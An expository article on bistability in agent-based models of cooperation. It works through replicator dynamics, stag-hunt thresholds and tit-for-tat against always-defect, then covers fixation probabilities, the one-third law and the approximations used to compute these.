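# Bistability in agent-based models of cooperation: when a population ends in all-cooperate or all-defect

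## The Prisoner's Dilemma in a population, and what two end states mean

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members play a game with one another and whose strategies spread or die out depending on how well they do. John Maynard Smith and George Price started the field in 1973 with a paper on why fighting animals so often stop short of serious injury. Economists, sociologists and physicists have since used it, often to study how cooperation can survive among agents who would each do better by not cooperating. Many of the answers come from agent-based models, which track each member of a population and give it a rule for changing its behaviour.

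Some of these models end in a homogeneous state, in which all agents cooperate or all defect. A model is bistable if two end states each attract the population from nearby, so that the starting point determines which one it reaches. The label is easy to misapply because a population can also drift into one of two homogeneous states by chance, even if neither attracts it. Counting final outcomes from a single starting mix cannot distinguish the two cases.

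### The game and the population

Models of cooperation usually start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the story of two prisoners and a prosecutor came from Albert Tucker. Four payoffs define the game: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R when both cooperate, the punishment P when both defect, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating against a defector. They must satisfy T > R > P > S. The usual values, which Robert Axelrod used in 1984, are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

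| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A player who cares only about its own payoff therefore defects whatever it expects the other to do. Two such players get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

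Now let a large population play this game, with every agent equally likely to meet every other. Such a population is well-mixed. If a share x of the agents cooperate, a cooperator earns 3x on average, since it gets 3 from cooperators and nothing from defectors. A defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The payoff advantage of cooperating is the difference:

x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P) = −2x − (1 − x) = −1 − x

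This advantage is negative for every possible x, falling from −1 when cooperators are very rare to −2 when nearly everyone cooperates. Because it never changes sign, there is no threshold share of cooperators, and the plain one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not bistable.

To turn payoffs into change over time, the standard tool is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Each strategy grows at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population average. With two strategies, and with πC and πD for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, this comes to

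dx/dt = x(1 − x)(πC − πD)

The factor x(1 − x) is there because the shares can change only when both types are present. For the payoffs above, the equation is dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x), which has an exact solution. If cooperators start at 99% of the population, their share falls to 50% after about 2.5 units of time and to 1% after about 6.5. (One unit is the time in which a rare strategy whose payoff is 1 above the average multiplies its share by about 2.7.) As selection removes cooperators, the population's average payoff, 1 + 3x − x², falls continuously from close to 3 towards 1.

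*Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), a review that uses these same four numbers, concludes that the replicator equation takes any population that starts with some defectors to all-defect. A static argument based on evolutionary stability supports the same conclusion. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare newcomers cannot invade it, and *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (2026) states that this criterion favours non-cooperation in a well-mixed social dilemma.

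Roca and colleagues list four conditions for the equation to hold: the population is infinitely large, agents meet at random so that each strategy earns its average payoff, there is no mutation, and the speed of change is proportional to the payoff difference. Agent-based models break at least the first condition, and often several of the others, so their results need checking against the equation and cannot simply be inferred from it.

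### Four patterns and one formula

The calculation works for any game with two strategies. Let A earn a against another A and b against B, and let B earn c against A and d against another B. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, write the replicator equation for the share x of A as

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − b − c + d)x + b − d]

The term in square brackets is the payoff advantage of A, which is linear in x. It equals b − d at x = 0 and a − c at x = 1. Ignoring ties, it can cross zero at most once, so its signs at these two endpoints determine which of four patterns occurs. In the table, A stands for cooperation and B for defection, so a, b, c, d are R, S, T, P.

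| Pattern | Condition | Example (a, b; c, d) | Where the line crosses zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation dominates | a > c, b > d | Harmony game (3, 1; 1, 0) | nowhere between 0 and 1 |
| Defection dominates | a < c, b < d | Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0; 5, 1) | nowhere between 0 and 1 |
| Coexistence | a < c, b > d | Hawk–Dove game (3, 1; 5, 0) | 1/3, stable |
| Bistability | a > c, b < d | Stag hunt (4, 0; 3, 3) | 3/4, unstable |

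Setting the bracket to zero gives the crossing point:

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d)

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula gives 1/(−1) = −1, which is not a possible share of a population. For the other two games it gives a possible share, but the population behaves in opposite ways around it. In the Hawk–Dove game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of its opponent, the population settles at one third cooperators from any mixed start. In the stag hunt, it moves away from three quarters cooperators. To tell whether a share is a resting point or a threshold, we have to check the signs at the two ends.

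In the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting stag is the better choice only if more than three quarters of the population do so. A population that starts with 76% hunting stag ends with everyone hunting stag, while one that starts at 74% ends with everyone hunting hare, although all of them would prefer to share a stag. Hauert (2003) explains in *2×2 games* that the position of the unstable point, which is 75% here, determines the size of each end state's basin of attraction, meaning the set of starting points that lead to it.

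Roca and colleagues mapped the whole range of such games by holding R at 1 and P at 0 and varying S and T. They started each game with cooperators making up one third, one half or two thirds of the population. Every Prisoner's Dilemma ended in full defection and every Harmony game in full cooperation. The starting share of cooperators affected the outcome only in the stag hunts.

In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, a lone cooperator among defectors loses out (P > S). The games differ only in whether a lone defector among cooperators gains, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R), or loses, as in the stag hunt (R > T). With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold share of cooperators is x* = 1/(4 − T). At T = 3 the threshold is 1, and only a population of pure cooperators stays cooperative. It falls to two thirds at T = 2.5, one half at T = 2 and one third at T = 1. Lowering the temptation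 T therefore widens the basin of cooperation, which extends from x* to 1.

A two-strategy Prisoner's Dilemma in a well-mixed population becomes bistable only when something turns the effective game into a stag-hunt type of coordination game. Repeated encounters can do this, because a reciprocator exploits nobody and defectors can exploit it only briefly. Reputation and punishment can too. For example, if every defector who exploits a cooperator then pays a fine of more than 2, the effective temptation falls below 3, although the cost of imposing the fine complicates matters. Payoffs that shift with the level of cooperation can have the same effect. In each case, single encounters may still look like a Prisoner's Dilemma, but R exceeds T in the payoffs that drive the spread of strategies, which are totalled over all encounters and their consequences.

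Network structure has a less visible effect, since it does not change anyone's payoffs. *Natural Selection between Two Games and Replicator Dynamics on Graphs* (2024) describes a result that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak obtained in 2006 for networks in which every agent has the same number of neighbours. On these networks, the population follows the ordinary replicator equation with a correction added to the payoff matrix, and the correction depends on the update rule. Changing who meets whom therefore affects the equation in the same way as changing the game.

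Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, point out that the four patterns hold only if the types would grow equally fast without the game. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1, R = −3, P = −4 and S = −5, in which the negative payoffs limit population growth. With equal intrinsic growth rates, defectors take over. If the cooperators' intrinsic rate rises from 1 to 1.5 while the defectors' stays at 1, the two types coexist, and solving the equations gives two cooperators in every eleven individuals. For bacteria or tumour cells, this is a serious objection to predicting the outcome from the payoff matrix alone. It matters less for models in which agents copy one another's behaviour and compare only payoffs.

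### Rules for changing behaviour

An agent-based model replaces the smooth growth of the replicator equation with an explicit update rule. There are a great many of them. The ones that matter most here are these:

- **Moran process.** One agent reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces an agent picked at random. Fitness is usually 1 − w + wπ, where π is the agent's payoff and w the intensity of selection. At w = 0 payoffs have no influence.
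- **Pairwise comparison with the Fermi function.** An agent picks another at random and copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp[w(own payoff − other's payoff)]). Equal payoffs give a coin toss. A better-scoring model is more likely to win a copy, but an agent sometimes adopts a worse strategy, and does so less often as w grows.
- **Unconditional imitation.** An agent copies the highest scorer in its neighbourhood, provided that score beats its own. Ties aside, chance plays no part.
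- **Best response.** An agent works out which strategy would pay best against what its neighbours are doing now, and adopts it, even if nobody in the population currently plays it.

The modeller also chooses when agents revise their strategies. Under synchronous updating, all agents revise at once, just as a whole generation of annual plants is replaced at once. Under asynchronous updating, they revise one at a time, usually in random order, which suits most social settings better. Some studies use both. For example, *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) starts with synchronous pairwise comparison, then repeats the exercise with one randomly chosen agent revising at each step.

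How does a rule for single agents lead back to an equation for the population? Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs* (2007), derive the link by keeping accounts of who switches. The share of cooperators rises as defectors convert and falls as cooperators do:

dx/dt = (1 − x) × (rate at which a defector converts) − x × (rate at which a cooperator converts)

The step from the agent model to this line approximates the spread of possible states by their average, which is safe when the population is large and the spread is narrow. The resulting mean-field equation tracks population averages and ignores both chance and who is next to whom. If agents copy a randomly met agent only when it earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings, the mean-field equation is the replicator equation, apart from the unit of time.

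With the Fermi function, the same calculation gives x(1 − x) tanh[w(πC − πD)/2]. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, flattens out for large payoff differences, so the population changes at a different speed. But it always has the same sign as the payoff difference and is zero in the same place, so the threshold does not move. The threshold is also the same under the Moran process and under best response, where the best reply switches from defecting to cooperating exactly at x*. In a large well-mixed population, the update rule therefore affects how fast the population changes but not where the threshold lies. Roca and colleagues stress that this no longer holds once agents have fixed neighbours.

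### Absorbing, attracting, and merely likely

The statement that a model "ends in all-cooperate or all-defect" can carry three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Having two end states can mean that both are absorbing, so the population can never leave them under the model's own rules. Under imitation, every homogeneous state is absorbing, whatever the payoffs, because no agent with a different strategy remains to copy. Szabó and Fáth note that with any mutation, however rare, the population can always leave such a state. Under best response, an agent can also bring back a strategy that has vanished. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the first agent to revise its strategy in an all-cooperate population will defect.

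Another claim is that the end states are attracting, meaning that a population that starts close to one tends to move closer. Whether this is true depends on the payoffs. The last claim is about the probability that the population finishes in a given state from a given start. The probability that one strategy takes over completely is called its fixation probability, and it depends on the game, the number of individuals who start with that strategy, the population size and the intensity of selection.

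In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a state can be absorbing without being attracting. Suppose 49 cooperators and one defector follow the Fermi rule with w = 1. All-cooperate is absorbing and only one step away, but the formula that Traulsen and Hauert derive for fixation probabilities gives the defector an 87% chance of taking over the population. In a coexistence game, both end states are absorbing and repelling. The population must eventually reach one of them, but the average wait grows exponentially with population size, so in practice nobody observes it. A stag hunt with rare mutation has two attracting states and no absorbing one.

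Neutral drift is the case most likely to be mistaken for bistability. Agents ignore payoffs and copy one another at random, with no mutation. At every step the number of cooperators is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so its expected value never changes. The population still eventually reaches all-cooperate or all-defect and stays there. If it starts with i cooperators out of N, the expected final number is i. Since the final number can only be N or 0, the chance of ending in all-cooperate is i/N, the starting share.

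When runs start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, half will end with everyone cooperating and half with everyone defecting. Starting with more cooperators makes more runs end in cooperation. There is no threshold or basin of attraction, and nothing pulls the population toward either end state, so it is not bistable even though these outcomes look like bistability. For example, a population with 90% cooperators has no tendency to gain more.

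Varying the starting share of cooperators helps distinguish drift from bistability. Plotted against that share, the probability that everyone ends up cooperating is a straight line under drift and a step-like curve in a bistable game. The table shows the probability that all 50 agents in a population end up hunting stag, calculated from Traulsen and Hauert's formula for the Fermi rule with the stag-hunt payoffs above. The threshold for these payoffs is about 38 agents.

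| Stag hunters at the start | w = 0 (drift) | w = 0.1 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 14% | 0.01% |
| 38 | 76% | 59% | 53% |
| 45 | 90% | 86% | 98% |

With w = 1, the chance that stag hunters take over rises from almost zero to nearly one as their starting number crosses the threshold. With w = 0.1, it rises gradually, and 45 stag hunters are slightly less likely to take over than under drift, even though they start above the threshold. Chance can carry the population back below the threshold, where selection favours hare hunters.

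A larger population also makes the step sharper. The range of starting shares over which the outcome is in real doubt shrinks in proportion to 1/√(wN), so quadrupling the number of agents halves it. Under neutral drift, a population that starts with 30% cooperators ends in all-cooperate in 30% of runs, regardless of its size.

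## Tit-for-tat against always-defect: how the starting share sets the odds

Repeating the game is the simplest way to turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. Reciprocators usually play tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) studies a population in which some agents play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Each pair plays n rounds on average. Two reciprocators cooperate in every round, while two defectors never cooperate. When a reciprocator meets a defector, the reciprocator gets the sucker's payoff in the first round, and then both defect for the remaining n − 1 rounds.

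| | Other plays tit-for-tat | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | a = Rn | b = S + P(n − 1) |
| Always-defect | c = T + P(n − 1) | d = Pn |

With the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and four rounds, these totals are a = 12, b = 3, c = 8 and d = 4.

A lone reciprocator among defectors earns less than they do however long the game lasts, because b falls short of d by P − S. A lone defector among reciprocators does worse than they do only if a exceeds c, which requires n > (T − P)/(R − P). For the usual payoffs this means more than two rounds. Beyond that point both homogeneous states attract, and the general formula for the threshold share becomes

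x* = (P − S)/[(P − S) + n(R − P) − (T − P)] = 1/(2n − 3)

The threshold is 1/3 for three rounds, 1/5 for four and 1/17 for ten. It falls because a defector can exploit a reciprocator only in the first round, while each further round between two reciprocators earns each of them 2 more than mutual defection would. In an infinite population playing four rounds, reciprocators take over if they start at 21% but die out if they start at 19%. In a finite population, either strategy can take over from both starting shares, and we can calculate the odds exactly.

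### The chance of takeover from any starting number

Suppose i of the N agents are reciprocators. Each agent plays everyone except itself, so the average payoffs are

reciprocator: [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)]/(N − 1)

defector: [ci + d(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1)

Nowak and colleagues used the Moran process, with fitness f(i) for a reciprocator and g(i) for a defector. At w = 1, the strongest selection this version allows, fitness equals the average payoff.

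At each step, the number of reciprocators rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. It falls when a defector reproduces and its copy replaces a reciprocator, and it rises when a reciprocator's copy replaces a defector. Both events involve one agent of each type, so the numbers of the two types cancel in the ratio of the events' probabilities. A fall is therefore g(i)/f(i) times as likely as a rise.

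Let φ(i) be the chance that reciprocators eventually take over from i. This chance must equal its own average value one step later. As Traulsen and Hauert show, rearranging that condition gives

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = [g(i)/f(i)] × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)]

So each additional reciprocator adds to the chance of takeover, and the amount it adds is g/f times what the previous one added. Since φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1, all these increments sum to 1. Write q(k) for the product of the first k ratios g/f, with q(0) = 1. Then

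φ(i) = [q(0) + q(1) + … + q(i − 1)] / [q(0) + q(1) + … + q(N − 1)]

Below the threshold, defectors are fitter, so the ratios exceed 1 and the increments grow. Above it, the ratios are less than 1 and the increments shrink. The chance of takeover therefore rises most steeply at the threshold, producing the S-shaped curve that distinguishes bistability from drift.

A population of five agents playing four rounds at w = 1 is small enough to work out by hand.

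| Reciprocators i | f(i) | g(i) | g/f | q(i) | φ(i) | Under drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.667 | 1.667 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 6 | 1.143 | 1.905 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7 | 0.933 | 1.778 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 9.75 | 8 | 0.821 | 1.459 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The denominator is 1 + 1.667 + 1.905 + 1.778 + 1.459 = 7.81. One reciprocator takes over with probability 1/7.81, two with probability (1 + 1.667)/7.81, and so on. With so few agents, selection shifts these probabilities only slightly from their values under drift, which rise in a straight line with the starting number of reciprocators. Three reciprocators are fitter than the two defectors, but their chance of taking over is slightly below the drift value because losing one reciprocator would make defectors fitter again.

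A single reciprocator among five agents does worse than the defectors, with a payoff of 3 against their 5 in the table, even though its share equals the threshold of 1/5. This is because agents do not play themselves, which raises the break-even point from 1 reciprocator to 2.6. If agents did play themselves, the lone reciprocator would average (12 + 4 × 3)/5 = 4.8 and each defector (8 + 4 × 4)/5 = 4.8. Without self-play, the reciprocator loses its only game worth 12, while each defector loses a game worth 4.

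Altrock and Traulsen (2009), in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, give the general point of equal fitness:

i* = [N(d − b) + a − d]/(a − b − c + d)

This threshold is Nx* plus a fixed shift of (a − d)/(a − b − c + d), which is 1.6 agents in the four-round game. The shift more than doubles the threshold in a population of five, moves it from 20 to 21.6 in a population of 100, and is negligible in a population of a million. When a small simulation doesn't match the replicator equation, it makes sense to correct for this shift before looking for a deeper reason.

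### Larger populations and a sharper threshold

The table gives the chance of takeover for larger populations playing the same four-round game at w = 1. The figures for 1,000 agents come from a large-population approximation to the formula.

| Reciprocators at the start | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| one agent | 0.23% | below one in ten trillion |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 40% | 47% |
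| 30% | 77% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 95% | above 99.99% |

If every run starts with 30% reciprocators, almost a quarter of runs with 100 agents would end in all-defect, even though 30% is well inside the basin of cooperation. With 1,000 agents, about one run in 800 would end that way.

The reason is in the products q(k). Near the threshold, the logarithm of g/f is close to a straight line that passes through zero at x*. Adding up a straight line gives a parabola, so the logarithm of q(k) is an upside-down parabola and q(k) itself is a bell curve centred on the threshold. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, use this bell curve to work out how the formula behaves in large populations. At w = 1 its standard deviation, as a share of the population, is

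√[π*/((a − b − c + d)N)]

where π* is the payoff that both types earn at the threshold. In the four-round game π* is 4.8, and the standard deviation comes to 0.98/√N.

The chance of takeover from a given start is the area under the bell curve to the left of that start, so it climbs from 10% to 90% over about 2.6 standard deviations. For 100 agents, this range covers 25% of the population, from 11 to 36 reciprocators by the exact formula. It covers 8% for 1,000 agents and 2.5% for 10,000. The number of agents in the range grows from 25 to about 80 to about 250, but more slowly than the population, so the threshold looks sharper in larger populations.

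Because the payoff π* is in the numerator, the width also depends on the general level of payoffs, which has no effect in the replicator equation. Adding 10 to every payoff in the four-round game leaves the payoff differences and the threshold unchanged, but it moves the ratio g/f closer to 1. In a population of 100, the standard deviation then grows from 10 agents to 17. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) gives examples of games with the same payoff differences that have completely different patterns of fixation once selection is no longer weak. A modeller who adds a constant to keep payoffs positive therefore changes the odds of each outcome.

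Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, ask more generally when the odds of takeover in a large Moran population match the basins of the replicator equation. They describe selection by a potential V whose slope is minus the fitness advantage of the focal type. The chance of takeover from a starting share x is the area under exp(2V/κ) from 0 to x, divided by the area from 0 to 1, where κ is about 2/(Nw). In a bistable game, V has a single peak at x*. As Nw grows, almost all the area lies near x*, so the chance of takeover approaches a step from 0 to 1 at x*, where the two basins meet.

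The replicator equation's basins may not match the odds in the Moran process when agents interact in larger groups, because the landscape can then have several hills. Every hilltop is a boundary between basins in the replicator equation, but in the Moran process nearly all of the area, and hence nearly all of the step in the odds, is at the highest hill. Tit-for-tat against always-defect has only one hill, so its basins reliably indicate the odds in a large population.

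### The one-third law

The best-known result of Nowak and colleagues concerns a single reciprocator in a population of defectors. Under drift its chance of taking over is 1/N. If its chance is higher than that, selection favours tit-for-tat replacing always-defect, even though every reciprocator is at a disadvantage until their number passes the threshold. For a population of size N and sufficiently weak selection, they prove that this happens when

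a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4)

For large N, the condition simplifies to a + 2b > c + 2d, which is equivalent to x* < 1/3. This is known as the one-third law. In a bistable game, weak selection in a large population favours a single newcomer if the threshold x* for its strategy is below one third.

The one-third threshold comes from how the formula weights the reciprocators' payoff advantage at each step. When selection is weak, each product q(k) is about 1 minus w times the sum of the advantages at 1, 2, …, k reciprocators. Adding the products counts the advantage at one reciprocator N − 1 times, the advantage at two N − 2 times, and the advantage at N − 1 only once. These weights fall linearly as the share of reciprocators rises, and the average share under them is 1/3. Because the advantage is linear in the share, its weighted average is positive exactly when the advantage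 is positive at a share of one third, which means that x* lies below one third. Traulsen and Hauert offer a different intuition, that during a takeover the newcomer meets its own type in a third of its encounters on average and the other type in two thirds.

Under the law, reciprocators need more than three rounds with the usual payoffs. They need more in small populations, because helping a partner there strengthens a large part of the competition. Nowak and colleagues calculate that they need more than 6.75 rounds in a population of four agents and more than 10.5 in a population of three. By the same condition, four rounds are enough if the population has at least ten members.

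The law appears to conflict with the table above. Four rounds give a threshold of 1/5, well below one third, and 100 agents are more than ten. Yet a lone reciprocator takes over with a probability of 0.23%, when drift alone would give it 1%. The explanation is that w = 1 is far from weak selection. The same formula gives very different answers as w changes:

| Intensity of selection w | Chance for one reciprocator among 100 agents |
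|---|---|
| 0 (drift) | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.23% |

Under weak selection, the number of reciprocators drifts almost randomly between 0 and N. Their chance of takeover therefore depends on both their disadvantage while rare and their advantage while common, and for a threshold of 1/5 the advantage outweighs the disadvantage. Under strong selection, reciprocators rarely become common enough to have the advantage. The products q(k) rise to almost 18 near the threshold, the denominator grows from 100 to 435, and the chance of takeover falls accordingly.

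The larger the population, the weaker selection must be for the one-third law to hold. According to Traulsen and Hauert, the law holds when Nw is much smaller than 1. When Nw is much larger than 1, the replicator equation's prediction applies again, and a rare, disadvantaged type has almost no chance. Sample and Allen (2016) make the same point in *The limits of weak selection and large population size* by taking the two limits in different orders. If selection first becomes weak and the population then becomes large, the one-third law follows. If the population becomes large first, a lone newcomer in a bistable game is never favoured, wherever the threshold lies. In the four-round game with w = 0.1, a lone reciprocator does slightly better than under drift in a population of 100, but in a population of 1,000 its chance is about 300 times smaller than under drift.

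A lone reciprocator has a better chance in a longer game, even under strong selection. The results below are for ten rounds and w = 1.

| Population size | Chance for one reciprocator | Under drift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 33% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 12% | 5% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.1% |

The chance that a lone reciprocator takes over, relative to its chance under neutral drift, first rises with population size and then falls. Nowak and colleagues found this hump for a wide range of payoffs and concluded that populations of intermediate size are best for starting cooperation. The effect is modest. At N = 100, a lone reciprocator is four times as likely to take over as it would be under drift, but it still fails 96% of the time.

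These results led Nowak and colleagues to revise the definition of evolutionary stability. They define a strategy as stable in a population of size N if selection opposes both the initial spread of a single newcomer and its eventual takeover. In the four-round game, always-defect meets the first condition at any population size but, under weak selection, fails the second once the population reaches ten. Infinite-population analysis uses only the first condition, so always-defect would count as stable in every case.

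Comparing the two strategies with each other is less sensitive to the order of the limits than comparing either with drift. Sample and Allen show that, in either order, one reciprocator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than one defector is to take over a population of reciprocators if a + b > c + d. This condition is equivalent to x* < 1/2, and for the usual payoffs it requires more than 2.5 rounds. In the population of 100 with four rounds and w = 1, a lone reciprocator has a 0.23% chance of taking over from defectors, while a lone defector has a chance of about two in ten billion of taking over from reciprocators.

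The one-third law holds well beyond the Moran process. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) credits Sabin Lessard and Véronique Ladret with showing that it covers a very large class of the random processes used in population genetics, though the paper also discusses exceptions. The law depends more on a constant population size than on the choice of process. In simulations of growing populations, *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) finds that stronger selection can raise a newcomer's chance of success even when the threshold is at or above one third. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* also suggests that no similar rule may hold when population size fluctuates. Agent-based models with a fixed number of agents avoid this problem, but they often use selection far too strong for the law to apply.

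### Approximations and where they fail

The formula for φ(i) is exact for any process in which the number of reciprocators changes by at most one at a time. A simulation of such a process can differ from it only through sampling error or a mistake in the code, so the formula is a good test of a new program. However, its long sums make it hard to see how φ(i) depends on the payoffs, and it does not extend to models with more strategies. Researchers have therefore developed several approximations, which they can check against exact values in a two-strategy game.

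Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, found a closed form for pairwise comparison with the Fermi function. Under this rule the ratio of falls to rises is exp[−w(πC − πD)], where πC and πD are now the average payoffs of reciprocators and defectors. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore exactly linear in the number of reciprocators, and the bell curve is no longer just an approximation near the threshold. Replacing the sums by integrals gives

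φ(i) = [erf(ξ(i)) − erf(ξ(0))]/[erf(ξ(N)) − erf(ξ(0))]

where erf is the error function, which measures area under a bell curve, and ξ(i) is proportional to the distance i − i*. The error shrinks as 1/N².

They tested the formula on populations of only 20 agents, where a large-N approximation should be least accurate. One game was a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, in which the two strategies have equal fitness when there are 11 cooperators. They ran 10,000 simulations from each starting number of cooperators, and the shares that ended in full cooperation lay on the predicted curves. With that many runs the standard error is at most half a percentage point, so any sizeable error in the formula would have been visible. They summed payoffs over 19 opponents, so an intensity of 0.1 in their paper is as strong as w = 1.9 for average payoffs.

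Selection intensities are not comparable between update rules either. In the four-round game with 100 agents, reciprocators that start with 10, 20 or 30 agents take over with probabilities of about 0.5%, 36% and 97% under the Fermi rule at w = 1. Under the Moran process at w = 1, the probabilities are 8.5%, 40% and 77%. The threshold is the same under both rules, but the Moran process responds to the ratio of the payoffs rather than their difference, and near the threshold a payoff difference of 1 is only about a fifth of the total. Two papers that both report w = 1 may describe blurred zones of very different widths.

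The diffusion approximation, also known as the Fokker–Planck approximation, is more general. It treats the share of reciprocators as a continuous quantity that selection pushes in one direction while random noise spreads it out. For the Moran process, it replaces the logarithm of f/g with 2(f − g)/(f + g), which is nearly equal when f and g are close. It is also common to then replace this expression with a straight line through the threshold. The small errors at each step add up in an exponent over all the steps between the start and the threshold.

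Mobilia and Assaf (2010), in *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection*, compared this straight-line version with the WKB (Wentzel-Kramers-Brillouin) method from quantum mechanics. The WKB method assumes that the increments φ(i + 1) − φ(i) are exponentials of N times a smooth function of the share, then solves for that function and its first correction in powers of 1/N. Because it keeps the full logarithm, it can estimate exponentially small probabilities.

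The first test used a Moran process with 100 agents and payoffs a = 4, b = 0.2, c = 0.3 and d = 3.8. At w = 0.1, the diffusion approximation was about 7% off for the smallest starting numbers. At w = 0.75, its errors were exponentially large, while the WKB result still agreed with the numerical values. The WKB result was also more accurate over a range of w in a second test, which used 200 agents, ten of them newcomers, and payoffs of 1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8.

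In a longer paper, *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, Assaf and Mobilia (2010) worked out where the diffusion approximation stops being reliable. The full version requires w to be well below N^(−1/3), and the straight-line version requires it to be well below N^(−1/2). For 100 agents, these bounds are about 0.2 and 0.1. They tested the WKB formula for 100 agents at w = 0.2 and w = 0.7, and all three methods for 150 agents starting with ten newcomers. Their benchmark was a numerical solution of the equation for the probabilities, which has no sampling noise. This matters because no practical number of simulation runs could estimate a chance of one in a trillion. They also explained that the straight-line approximation works so well for the Fermi rule because the exact exponent is already a straight line.

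The bounds on w are rules of thumb for games whose payoffs differ by large factors. In Mobilia and Assaf's test case, at w = 0.75, a lone newcomer has a fitness of about 0.4 and the residents about 3.1. The ratio is much smaller in the four-round game, where at w = 1 a lone reciprocator in a large population gets about 3 and the defectors about 4. Even at this maximum w, the full diffusion approximation of a lone reciprocator's chance is off by only about 1% for 100 agents and 8% for 1,000. The straight-line version overstates the chance by a factor of about 1.6 for 100 agents and more than 100 for 1,000.

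Errors of this kind hardly show on a graph of takeover odds, because they affect probabilities that are close to zero. Chalub and Souza bound the absolute error of their continuous formula, and for the standard Moran process the bound is of order Nw². If fitness is an exponential function of payoff, the bound improves to order w/N for a bistable game. A small absolute error is enough to predict which way most runs go from a mixed start, but predicting how often a single reciprocator takes over a population of defectors requires a small relative error, so the exact formula or WKB is safer there.

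### When selection becomes very strong

The blurred zone also narrows as selection strengthens at a fixed population size. The standard Moran process limits this narrowing because selection strength, w, cannot exceed 1, where fitness equals payoff. Traulsen and colleagues found a smooth transition between the two end states even at w = 1. Selection strength has no upper limit under the Fermi rule or in a Moran process where fitness is an exponential function of payoff.

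Altrock and Traulsen derived the limit, in which the chance of takeover is 0 for every start below i*, 1 for every start above it, and 1/2 for a start exactly at i*, which is possible only if i* is a whole number. In their example with ten agents, the two types have equal fitness at 5.32, so five agents of the first type always lose and six always win. For the population of five playing four rounds, the chances of 0.13, 0.34, 0.59 and 0.81 become 0, 0, 1 and 1. With 12 agents, i* is exactly 4. Four reciprocators and eight defectors then earn the same, so the first change in their numbers is equally likely to go either way, and it determines which type takes over.

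Even in this limit, the length of a run depends on chance under most update rules. The Fermi rule often picks two agents with the same strategy, which changes nothing, and a Moran process with random deaths may replace an agent with another of the same type. Altrock and Traulsen removed this last source of randomness by making less fit agents more likely to die as well as less likely to reproduce. Under very strong selection, every step then moves the population one agent closer to the end state on its side of the threshold. This is the behavior expected from the replicator equation, even with as few as five agents.

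## The same contest over long times: speed, mutation and a third strategy

The duration of a takeover has to be calculated separately from its odds. Antal and Scheuring calculated the average for a single newcomer in a Moran process, counting only the runs in which its strategy wins. Under drift, the average in a population of N agents is N(N − 1) steps, each consisting of one birth and one death. For 100 agents this is 9,900 steps, or 99 generations if N steps count as a generation.

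In a bistable game, the average takeover time grows only in proportion to N ln N. For the four-round game at w = 1, the exact formula gives about 3,140 steps with 100 agents, a third of the neutral time. With 1,000 agents it gives roughly 48,000 steps, against 999,000 in the neutral case. A lone reciprocator among 1,000 agents almost never takes over, but when it does, it usually needs only about 50 generations.

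When reciprocators start out rare and still take over, they usually do so quickly, because a few reciprocators who linger below the threshold nearly always die out. Once they pass the threshold, selection favours them until they take over. Runs spend much of their time near the two ends, where one strategy is so rare that most births and deaths leave its numbers unchanged. With 100 agents, the ten compositions nearest each end account for 40% of the steps.

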